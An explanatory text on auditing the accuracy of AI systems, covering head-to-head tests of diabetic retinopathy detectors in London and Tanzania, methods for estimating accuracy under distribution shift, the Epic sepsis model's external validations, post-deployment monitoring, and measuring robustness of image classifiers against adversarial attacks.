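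Every algorithm in the test either had regulatory approval or was already in use in clinics. A hospital that owned one of them could not find out whether it was algorithm A. In *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025) compare this anonymity to a cancer trial that reports a drug's benefit without naming the drug. They add that the results were worse than those the companies had reported from their own tests.

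Cleland and colleagues recommend a procedure for future comparisons:

- define the medical use and setting, and search systematically for approved systems that fit
- use a representative dataset that no participant has trained on, with enough of the critical cases, including in important subgroups
- fix the required performance in advance and register the study, as researchers do with clinical trials
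- admit only companies that agree to publication under their names, and publish the list of those invited
- repeat the test when new systems or versions appear.

Several of them also worked on the London study, so their advice unsurprisingly matches it closely. Setting the required level of performance in advance, as they recommend, would have prevented most of the confusion over which systems passed.

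### The same products in Tanzania

Cleland also led a comparison in the Kilimanjaro region of Tanzania, published in August 2026. According to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026), the researchers tested four systems on 2,068 photographs of 689 people. Trained graders from the English programme provided the right answers, and a senior grader settled disagreements. There were 379 referable cases, 93 of them proliferative. SELENA+, a system that was not in the London test, had a sensitivity of 91.8% and a specificity of 72.9%. The other three came from companies that had taken part in London:

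| System | London: sensitivity | London: specificity | Tanzania: sensitivity | Tanzania: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OphtAI | 83.5% | 74.5% | 83.9% | 79.0% |
| Remidio | 80.3% | 80.9% | 93.7% | 70.3% |
| MONA | 75.2% | 86.5% | 89.5% | 76.8% |

The London sensitivities here count ungradable visits as disease because the main Tanzanian figures also include those visits. OphtAI had the highest sensitivity of the three systems in London and the lowest in Tanzania. Its sensitivity was nearly the same in both places, while Remidio's and MONA's were 13 and 14 percentage points higher in Tanzania.

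Chance is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap between OphtAI and Remidio. With 379 cases, the 95% interval is about 80% to 87% for OphtAI and 91% to 96% for Remidio. But the researchers did not design the study to find the best system, and smaller differences, such as the two points between SELENA+ and Remidio, could easily be due to chance.

The patients did differ. About a quarter of the referable cases in Tanzania were proliferative, compared with 8% in London, and every system finds proliferative disease more easily than mild disease. This probably helped raise Remidio's and MONA's figures, but it can't explain why OphtAI came last. In London, OphtAI was at most 1.3 points behind either of the others on any grade of referable disease, and it flagged more of the ungradable visits than either. No mix of those London cases would put it ten points behind Remidio, so at least one system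 must have behaved differently on patients with the same grade.

A different threshold could have caused this. Among patients without referable disease, OphtAI raised the most false alarms of the three systems in London and the fewest in Tanzania, as expected if its threshold was stricter in Tanzania. The London study's *Supplementary appendix* (2025) gives results at a second threshold for OphtAI but not for MONA or Remidio. The International Centre for Eye Health notes that the four systems had different thresholds for referral, so a "positive" may not have meant the same thing for each system, or the same thing as in London. A change of threshold fits the figures well, but the summary of the Tanzanian results does not give the thresholds.

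Some of the gap comes from poor photographs. When the Tanzanian researchers excluded photographs that the human graders could not grade, sensitivity rose to between 91.2% and 96.6%, and the difference between the highest and lowest systems fell from 9.8 percentage points to 5.4. The companies may also have changed their software between the two studies, and the cameras may have suited some systems better than others. A health service choosing between OphtAI and Remidio should therefore test both systems on its own photographs, using the software version and threshold it would actually get.

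The choice of system would have mattered much less for proliferative disease. Three systems found all 93 cases and SELENA+ missed one, but a system that missed none of the 93 could still have a true miss rate of about 3%.

### The companies that stayed away

Seventeen of the 25 companies approached in London did not take part, and the Tanzanian researchers ended up with four of the 26 systems they had first identified, partly because companies declined or never replied. The published ranges therefore cover only systems whose companies volunteered. Some companies that withdrew from the London study said they were not confident their system would perform well on the data. Others said they could not deliver the software in time, or that it did not give results specific to diabetic retinopathy. Rudnicka and colleagues also suggest that the volunteers may have developed their systems on populations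 like London's, which would make the results better than they would be elsewhere.

Anonymity doesn't seem to have attracted many more participants. Five of 23 companies took part in the American study, which promised them anonymity, and five of the first 22 took part in the London study, which did not. But the studies differed in other ways, and the prospect of selling to the NHS may have made up for the risk of a bad result under the company's name. Two of the American participants, Airdoc and Retina-AI Health, were on the London list but did not take part there. The American study identified their scores only by letter, so outsiders can't tell whether they did badly.

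A company's absence is weak evidence against its product, though. Google's ARDA, Thirona's RetCAD and SELENA+ were all on the London list but did not take part. *A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy in Remote Australia* tested them on 94 people, most of them First Nations Australians, and all three did well. ARDA detected referable disease in all 39 photographs that showed it, but with so few photographs its true sensitivity could be as low as 91%. The percentages for SELENA+ correspond to 33 of 36, so it was presumably not scored on three of the 39.

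## Checking accuracy when conditions differ from the test

The retinal systems ranked differently in Tanzania and London, so results from one health service poorly predicted results in another. Researchers call a difference between the cases in a test and the cases a system processes in use a distribution shift. Auditors can estimate its effect on accuracy in several ways, each of which works only if some assumption about the shift is true.

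### Three kinds of shift

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The right answer for any given input | A clinic with older patients starts to use the melanoma detector |
| Label shift | How common each class is | What the cases in each class look like | The detector moves to a specialist clinic, where more of the moles are melanomas |
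| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input | Possibly everything else | A shop shortens its refund period, so a request that deserved a refund last month no longer does |

If x is the input and y the right answer, covariate shift leaves P(y | x) unchanged, label shift leaves P(x | y) unchanged, and concept shift changes P(y | x). Real changes often mix the three. Older patients have more melanomas, so the clinic in the first example would probably see more cancer as well as different photographs. Workado's customers probably faced a mixture too, because they checked blog posts with a model trained on research abstracts.

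As the melanoma detector showed, predictive values depend on how common the condition is. After a pure label shift, a deployer can recalculate them from the sensitivity s, the specificity c and the new share π of positive cases:

positive predictive value = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

If a system has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a positive result is correct 95% of the time when half the cases are positive, but only 27% of the time when 2% are. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this drop, because it rises from 92.5% to 94.9%. If an auditor publishes sensitivity and specificity, each deployer can repeat this calculation with their own share of positive cases. The result will be misleading if the positive cases also differ from those in the test, for instance because the deployer's patients have milder disease.

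### Cases of a kind nobody tested

An auditor can't certify a system's accuracy on kinds of cases she hasn't tested unless she assumes something about them. Suppose the untested kinds make up a share u of real cases, and the system's accuracy on the rest is a. If it gets all the untested kinds wrong, its overall accuracy is (1 − u)a, and if it gets them all right, its overall accuracy is (1 − u)a + u. When a tenth of real cases are outside the test and tested accuracy is 98%, overall accuracy can be anywhere from 88.2% to 98.2%, and testing more cases of the kinds already covered would not narrow this range.

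An auditor can estimate a system's overall accuracy more precisely by labelling a random sample of unfamiliar cases, meaning those of a kind the test didn't cover. Suppose the system is 98% accurate on familiar cases, and 10% of the cases it handles in use are unfamiliar. If it gets 160 of 200 randomly drawn unfamiliar cases right, its accuracy on them is probably between 74% and 85%, which puts its overall accuracy between 95.6% and 96.7%. This works only if the auditor can recognise the unfamiliar cases, such as children's moles when the test covered adults.

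The same input can have a different right answer in a new setting. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) considered an auditor who knows everything about the original setting and exactly how common each input is in the new one, but has no right answers from the new one. They proved that she can work out an arbitrary system's accuracy there only if her assumptions about the shift leave just one possible relation between the new inputs and their right answers. No method of estimating accuracy without those answers can therefore work for every kind of shift.

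For example, suppose 10% of the moles in the melanoma detector's original test are melanomas. With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the detector flags 13.5% of all moles, and its accuracy is 94.5%. At a new clinic, it flags 30.5% of moles, and nobody has yet established which of them are melanomas.

- If this is a label shift, sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Melanomas must then make up 30% of the moles, because 0.90 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 30.5%. The detector's accuracy is 93.5%.
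- If this is a covariate shift in which a flag means the same as before, two-thirds of the flagged moles are still melanomas, and accuracy is 89.0%.

Both explanations fit the unlabelled data perfectly. Theorists have proved bounds on how much accuracy can fall, but these depend on how the right answers in the test setting and the new one are related. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the term for this relation, λ, generally can't be estimated without labels from the new setting.

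### Testing at several sites

The most direct method is to collect fresh labels at several hospitals, shops or schools. To apply the results elsewhere, the auditor has to assume that other sites resemble the ones she tested.

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list results from nine hospitals for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and averaged 0.65. Every hospital contributed more than 33,000 admissions, so chance explains little of the variation. The 95% confidence interval for the average is about 0.60 to 0.71, but a tenth hospital needs a prediction interval, which is much wider:

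mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here k is the number of sites, s is the standard deviation between them (0.069), and t is a multiplier that depends on k (2.31 for nine sites). The result ranges from about 0.49 (no better than guessing) to 0.82 (fairly good). Adding more patients at the same nine hospitals would hardly narrow this range.

The formula also treats the hospitals as a random sample of all hospitals. These nine belonged to one network, and a hospital outside it could differ more. An auditor with a fixed budget should usually test fewer cases at more sites, including some that had no part in the system's development.

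### Reweighting the original test

If the auditor can't get new labels, she can give more weight to the old test cases that resemble the new setting. This method, called importance weighting, assumes covariate shift. Each case gets a weight w equal to how common its kind of input is in the new setting divided by how common it was in the test:

estimated accuracy = sum of the weights of the correct cases / sum of all the weights

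Suppose a test of 1,000 patients included 100 over the age of 80. The system was right for 80% of them and for 96% of the others, or 94.4% overall. To estimate its accuracy at a clinic where half the patients are over 80, a verifier gives each older patient in the test a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each younger one a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The estimated accuracy is 88%.

The estimate now depends heavily on 100 people. A common measure of the lost information is:

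effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

This gives 360, so the weighted test provides about as much information as 360 equally weighted cases. Its 95% margin of error is therefore 3.4 points, compared with 1.4 for the original test. The formula is only a rule of thumb. Calculating the margin separately for the two age groups gives 4.0 points, because the older patients' results are also more variable. When the weights depend on many characteristics instead of one, a few cases can end up with most of the weight. If the test included nobody over 80, reweighting cannot show how accurate the system is for that group.

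*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when the assumption is wrong. The study used a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. In one simulation, more customers had really become inactive. In another, a failed link between two databases caused half the customers to be recorded as having zero activity, though many were still listening. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score. The optimal transport method assumes the opposite of importance weighting here, that the recorded inputs have changed but the customers' behaviour has not.

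| What changed | Assume no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The database link | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting worked extremely well for the real change in behaviour but was worse than doing nothing for the database fault, because it treated active customers with a recorded zero as if they had stopped listening. Neither method worked when the behaviour change and the fault happened together. Leest and colleagues instead use records from the data pipeline to identify the fault, reproduce it on old cases with known answers, and adjust separately for changes in the population. This generally gave better estimates, but an outside auditor would need access to the provider's or deployer's data systems to do it.

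Weights for label shift can fail in the same way. In simulations for *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025), one badly biased estimator gave "95%" intervals for an average outcome that contained the true value only 22% of the time. Intervals from more flexible estimators contained it 95% to 97% of the time. A narrow margin of error after reweighting is therefore not evidence that the assumed shift is correct.

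### Predicting accuracy from unlabelled cases

Another group of methods uses the system's own confidence scores. Garg and colleagues' Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) works as follows:

1. The auditor measures accuracy on old cases with known answers, say 90%.
2. She finds the confidence threshold that 90% of those cases exceed, say 0.7.
3. She runs the system on unlabelled cases from the new setting.
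4. If 82% of them exceed 0.7, she estimates the new accuracy as 82%.

The method assumes that the share of cases above the threshold will still match the share of right answers. When Garg and colleagues tested the more accurate of ATC's two versions, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on new versions of the ImageNet photographs and 1.6 on Amazon reviews. The average error was between 6.6 and 18.3 points on new subpopulations, such as when a model that learned to recognise dogs from some breeds has to classify other breeds, and older methods had even larger errors there.

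*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. It counted a method as effective if the rank correlation between the models' estimated and true accuracy exceeded 0.7, where 1 means a perfect ranking. On CIFAR-10 images with artificial blur, noise and similar defects, nine of the ten methods were effective. ATC was effective on 19 of the 29 datasets, but its correlation was 0.30 on tissue samples from a new hospital and 0.05 on a difficult subgroup of chest X-rays.

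Most of the methods did badly on subgroups that broke a pattern in the training data. Yu and colleagues tested ten methods on three such datasets, and at most one method was effective on each. In one dataset, a set of celebrity photographs, most of the blond people were women, so models learned to associate blond hair with women and classified blond men as not blond with high confidence. A method that relies on confidence will overestimate accuracy in such cases, and these are the cases an auditor most needs to find. Rank correlation is also a lenient standard for an audit, because a method that overestimated every model's accuracy by ten percentage points would still rank the models perfectly.

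*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes a newer method that combines the tested model's predictions with those of a second, general-purpose model. It uses the combined predictions in place of the right answers and measures how often the tested model agrees with them. It consistently beat representative earlier methods in the paper's experiments. It could still fail if both models make the same mistake, so an auditor should use such estimates to decide where to collect labels, not to confirm a declared figure.

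### Accuracy on the line

Models that do better on familiar cases usually do better on unfamiliar ones too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that the relation is often surprisingly regular. If Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the results for many models fall close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy in the new setting) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(accuracy in the original setting)

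For example, if α is −0.5 and β is 1, a model with 95% accuracy in the original setting will have about 87% in the new one, and a model with 98% will have about 94%. Across 219 models tested on original and newly collected ImageNet photographs, the line explained 99.6% of the variation on this scale. It explained 98.4% for satellite images from later years.

To use the line, an auditor needs labelled cases from the new setting so that she can fit the line to other models' results, and she has to assume that the provider's system falls on it too. She could often use the same cases to test the system directly. The line is more useful when the provider won't let her run its system on the new cases but has published a reliable result on the original ones.

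The tissue samples are an exception. Models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals used for training ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Miller and colleagues attribute the shift largely to differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue. For wildlife photographs from new cameras, the line explained 88% of the variation among models already trained on ImageNet but only 54% among the others.

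Across a group of systems, higher accuracy on the test can even tend to go with lower accuracy under other conditions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that this can happen when training labels contain errors and the inputs contain irrelevant features, because a model can use those features to fit the errors. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found the same pattern in real data, including three tests of whether one sentence follows from another. In such cases, a buyer who chose the system with the highest declared accuracy would tend to get one of the worst for her own use.

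### Worst cases within stated limits

An auditor can calculate a lower limit on accuracy under a stated range of shifts instead of predicting the new accuracy. If the error rate is e, accuracy in any group that makes up at least a share α of the tested cases can't be lower than 1 − e/α. For a system with 98% accuracy, the limit is 90% for groups that make up at least 20% of the cases and 60% for groups that make up at least 5%. It falls to zero at 2%, since all the errors could belong to one group of that size.

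This limit is usually too pessimistic, because errors rarely all fall in one group. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) considers only groups defined by chosen characteristics, such as age. It also looks for the smallest share α at which every larger group still gets acceptable performance. A deployer can then compare α with the shares of the groups she serves. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) lets the auditor hold some parts of the data fixed while others shift, such as keeping the same patients but changing how often doctors order a test.

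A model's accuracy can depend heavily on doctors' habits. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) examines a simulated model that predicts illness partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. The model's accuracy falls most when sick patients become less likely to get the test and healthy patients become more likely to get it.

These calculations cover only the shifts the auditor allowed for, and they need enough cases from each group. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), most datasets had only two validation cases in each minority group. Scores averaged over the groups were much higher on the validation data than on the final test, partly because the researchers could select a model that got both cases right by luck.

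The worst case also depends on how the deployer will use the predictions. If a clinic has room for only 50 patients, it needs the model to put the right 50 at the top of the list. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (2024) found that looking for the shift that lowers accuracy most can underestimate how badly such a decision could turn out.

### Stress tests

In a stress test, the auditor deliberately creates or collects difficult conditions, such as blurred photographs, unusual cameras or misspelled requests. *OODBench* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. GPT-4o, by then an old model, was right on 87% of ordinary cases, 75% of shifted cases and 59% of a harder shifted set. Asking models to reason step by step did not reliably help. It raised Gemini's score on the harder set from 57% to 69% but lowered its score on the easier shifted set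 from 77% to 69%.

A stress test can reveal failures only under conditions the auditor thought to test. It can show that a system fails on blurred photographs, but its average score is a poor guide to accuracy in use, because the auditor chose how many blurred photographs to include. To estimate accuracy in use, the auditor needs the deployer to supply the share of photographs that are blurred. If that share is 5% at a clinic, and accuracy is 98% on clear photographs and 80% on blurred ones, overall accuracy there is 97.1%.

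Artificial defects are also a poor substitute for natural differences. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, label-free methods performed much better on artificial defects than on most real shifts. A system that handles added noise may still fail on slides stained at another hospital. An auditor should include real photographs from the cameras, clinics and groups for which the system is most likely to fail.

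### The Epic sepsis model

The sepsis model tested at the nine hospitals came from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gave each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system, found that the model had an AUROC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, about one in eight of which involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

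Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of federal health agencies and ignored alerts that came after clinicians had acted. Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, as saying that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis but had used an imprecise definition that was not clinically meaningful.

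Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model as hospitals should before using it, and had picked a low threshold suited to a team that wants to check many patients. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* also cites a study of 11,500 patients that associated Epic's system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients.

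The objection about the threshold is weak because AUROC covers all thresholds, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms but missed even more sepsis cases than the 67% already missed. The 183 patients are a real potential benefit, but there were about 38 alerts for every such patient. The objection about tuning is stronger, because a claim about a locally tuned model differs from a claim about the model as delivered.

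University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients that suggested why the model could look good in one analysis and bad in another. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers included predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The researchers suspected that the model was picking up doctors' own suspicions from the tests and treatments they ordered. The accuracy of such a model could easily change at a hospital where doctors order tests and treatments differently.

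The nine-hospital study fits that explanation but does not prove it. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of the model's first version and got an AUROC of 0.65. The interval, 0.61 to 0.70, is entirely below Epic's range.

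### What changed in version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. The table shows the results at the threshold where the model detected 60% of the sepsis cases included in the analysis.

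| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site, and its results were broadly in line with the AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. It did nearly as well when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. The declared accuracy was therefore much closer to the measured accuracy than before.

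A buyer would still need local results. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. At a threshold of 37, the model caught 60% of cases at Emory and would have caught fewer at Michigan. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model doesn't give reliable scores for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

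Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition used to train the model, it was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. In more than two-thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and the model could easily rank most of these patients below those with sepsis. An auditor at a hospital that wants alerts only for admitted patients should use the 0.75 figure.

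Wong and colleagues report that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. A hospital therefore has to check which version a favourable result applies to.

### Monitoring after release

Conditions can also change after a deployer has tested a system on her own cases, so she needs regular checks even if nobody updates the system. These checks are difficult because the right answers are often not known until later. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains, and that a loan was bad only months after granting it. If the bank counts every unresolved case as harmless, the system's measured accuracy will be wrong, so it should score only cases old enough for the outcome to be known.

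While they wait, many deployers use drift alarms, which go off when recent inputs differ from those of a reference period. Leest and colleagues note that such alarms are only weakly correlated with actual losses in performance. A short delay in updating one important data field may do much more harm than a fault that wipes out a whole group of fields. Alarms based on statistical significance also become too sensitive when there is a lot of data. With a million patients a week whose ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, a change of about three weeks in the average age would trigger one.

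Drift alarms can also miss serious failures. If a shop changes its refund policy but customers keep sending the same kinds of request, the agent's decisions become wrong without any change in its inputs. A failure in a small group may hardly affect the overall statistics. And if the system was already inaccurate in the reference period, an alarm that detects only change will not go off.

The best remedy is to label a random sample of recent cases regularly. Suppose a deployer checks 100 cases a month from a system with a declared accuracy of 95%, and investigates if she finds ten or more errors. She has about a 94% chance of detecting a fall to 85% in the first month, but only a 55% chance of detecting a fall to 90%. If accuracy remains at 95%, she has about a 3% chance of a false alarm each month, or 29% over a year. A sequential test can limit the yearly risk of false alarms and combine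 evidence from several months to eventually detect smaller falls.

A system in use can also influence the labels used to test it. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompted a doctor to order them could therefore turn the patient into a "sepsis case" and make the model look more accurate than it was. If early treatment prevents sepsis, a correct warning can look like a false alarm. Running the model silently, as Mass General Brigham did, avoids both problems, but the hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study already depended on its alerts. Wong and colleagues instead compared sepsis rates before and after version 2 was introduced and found no significant change, which makes a large effect on the labels less likely but doesn't rule out a small one.

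## Checking accuracy when someone is trying to cause errors

A new camera or an older group of patients can make a system less accurate without anyone intending it, but some systems also face people who want them to fail. Suppose an online marketplace uses an AI filter to block photographs of ivory, and the filter catches 99% of the ivory in a random sample of listings. A seller needs only one photograph to get through. If one in 10,000 slightly altered versions of his photograph fools the filter, an auditor who tries 100 random alterations has about a 1% chance of finding one, while a seller who tries 50,000 has about a 99% chance and can reuse any version that works.

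In a random sample, each kind of failure appears about as often as it does in ordinary use, but an attacker can trigger a rare failure every time. The auditor therefore has to search for failures as well as sample at random, and the provider has to declare a different kind of figure from average accuracy in ordinary use.

### Robust accuracy

That figure is robust accuracy, the share of test cases that a system still gets right when an attacker may alter the input within a threat model. The threat model states what the attacker knows, may change and can spend. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the permitted changes to an image by a distance. If the system correctly puts image x in class c, the attacker may submit any valid image z for which d(x, z) ≤ ε, and he succeeds if the system puts z in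 another class. Researchers mostly use two distances:

- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single colour value. These values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move each one by up to 8 steps, which is hard to see.
- The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little.

A case counts towards robust accuracy only if the system is right for every permitted z. The unaltered image is one of these, so robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy. Robust accuracy also depends heavily on ε. One model that Croce and Hein attacked was right on 91% of unaltered images. Under attack, it was right on 48% when ε was 4/255 and 10% when ε was 8/255.

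### Upper and lower bounds

Nobody can test every permitted image. A tiny colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and with 17 choices for each, the number of versions has about 3,780 digits. An auditor can attack the system instead, by searching for a permitted image that causes an error. If she finds one, the case is not robust. If she doesn't, a better search might still succeed. She can also look for a certificate, a mathematical proof that no permitted image changes the answer. If she finds no proof, the case may be robust anyway. Therefore:

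share of cases proved ≤ robust accuracy ≤ share of cases that survive the attack

Croce and Hein give upper and lower bounds on the robust accuracy of a model that reads handwritten digits. Its developers had reported 96.38%. An attack lowered the figure to 93.96%, and a certificate proved at least 93.32%. The developers' figure was therefore too high, but they could correctly have declared 93%. An auditor could not have settled a claim of 93.6% without a stronger attack or a better proof. These bounds apply to the 10,000 test images, and sampling adds a margin of error of about half a percentage point for other digits of the same kind.

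The bounds are not always so close. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 60 artificial problems, many with planted errors that standard attacks have trouble finding. A simple tool that relied on a standard attack found no errors, while the competition's winner found errors in 45 problems. If each problem were a test case, that attack alone would have given an estimated robust accuracy of 100%, although the true figure was at most 25%.

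### How AutoAttack lowered the published figures

In the years before 2020, researchers published many defences against altered images, and most tested them with projected gradient descent or something weaker. This attack works as follows:

1. It starts from the original image or a random permitted image near it.
2. It calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each value would affect the loss, a measure of how wrong the system's answer is.
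3. It changes the image by one step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the new image is outside the permitted range, it moves it back to the nearest permitted one.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, often 100 times or more.

The attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the system's robustness. The step may be too long or too short. If the system is extremely confident, the computer may also round the gradient to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. A developer can cause this by accident by multiplying all of the system's scores by a large number, which doesn't change any of its decisions.

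Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack, which needs no adjustment for each new system:

| Attack | How it searches |
|---|---|
| APGD with the usual loss | Follows the gradient and halves its step when progress stalls |
| APGD with a ratio loss | Does the same with a loss that multiplying the scores doesn't affect |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that causes an error |
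| Square Attack | Makes random changes and keeps those that help, using only the system's scores |

A case counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds. Using different attacks is important because a single one can miss most of a model's failures. One model was right on 89% of images under the attack in the first row of the table, but on none under the attack in the second row.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of 49 models. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, including eight where it was more than 30. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and the original researchers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation. Croce and Hein also tested six models that add randomness, three of them at two limits. All nine results were lower than the developers had reported.

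The order of the models changed as well. Among 25 models tested on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the one with the highest published figure dropped to 17th place when its accuracy fell from 68.7% to 36.5%. The new leader's figure fell only from 62.5% to 59.5%. A buyer who trusted the published figures would have picked a system that failed on nearly two-thirds of images under attack. Some of the original figures came from only part of the test set, which may explain small differences but hardly a fall of 32 points. Such falls do not suggest dishonesty, since even researchers who tried to follow published testing guidelines had overestimated their defences.

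### Where the ranking stands now

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public ranking based on AutoAttack, and the organisers invite other researchers to attack the listed models with methods adapted to each defence. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the ranking shows both the AutoAttack result and the best known figure for each model. An auditor should use the lowest accuracy that any valid attack has produced, because every attack gives an upper bound on the model's true accuracy under attack, and the lowest bound is the closest to it.

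*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 models in the ranking's four main divisions and compared each with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design where one could be found.

| Images and limit | Models | Average accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
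| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 limit reaches 75.3% accuracy under attack, about 16 points more than the leader in 2020. It still fails on a quarter of images after changes that people would barely notice. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.6%, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%, so a customer who is never attacked would get about 13 times as many errors from the robust model. A provider should therefore publish ordinary accuracy beside robust accuracy.

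### Randomised smoothing

An attack can't prove that a system is robust, but randomised smoothing can, at least with high probability. The method turns any classifier into a new one that adds random noise to each input many times and gives the most frequent answer. The noise drowns out small deliberate changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify an image in these steps:

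1. Choose the noise level σ, measured on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.
2. Run the original classifier on 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent class, A.
3. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it answers A.
4. From this count, calculate a lower limit p for the probability of A, using a method that sets the limit too high at most 0.1% of the time.
5. If p is above one half, certify the image within radius R. Otherwise, give no certificate.

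The radius, measured as an ℓ2 distance, is:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the same probit function that relates accuracy in two settings. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. No change shorter than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. A more general formula, R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), also uses an upper limit q on the probability of the second most likely class. The steps above set q to 1 − p.

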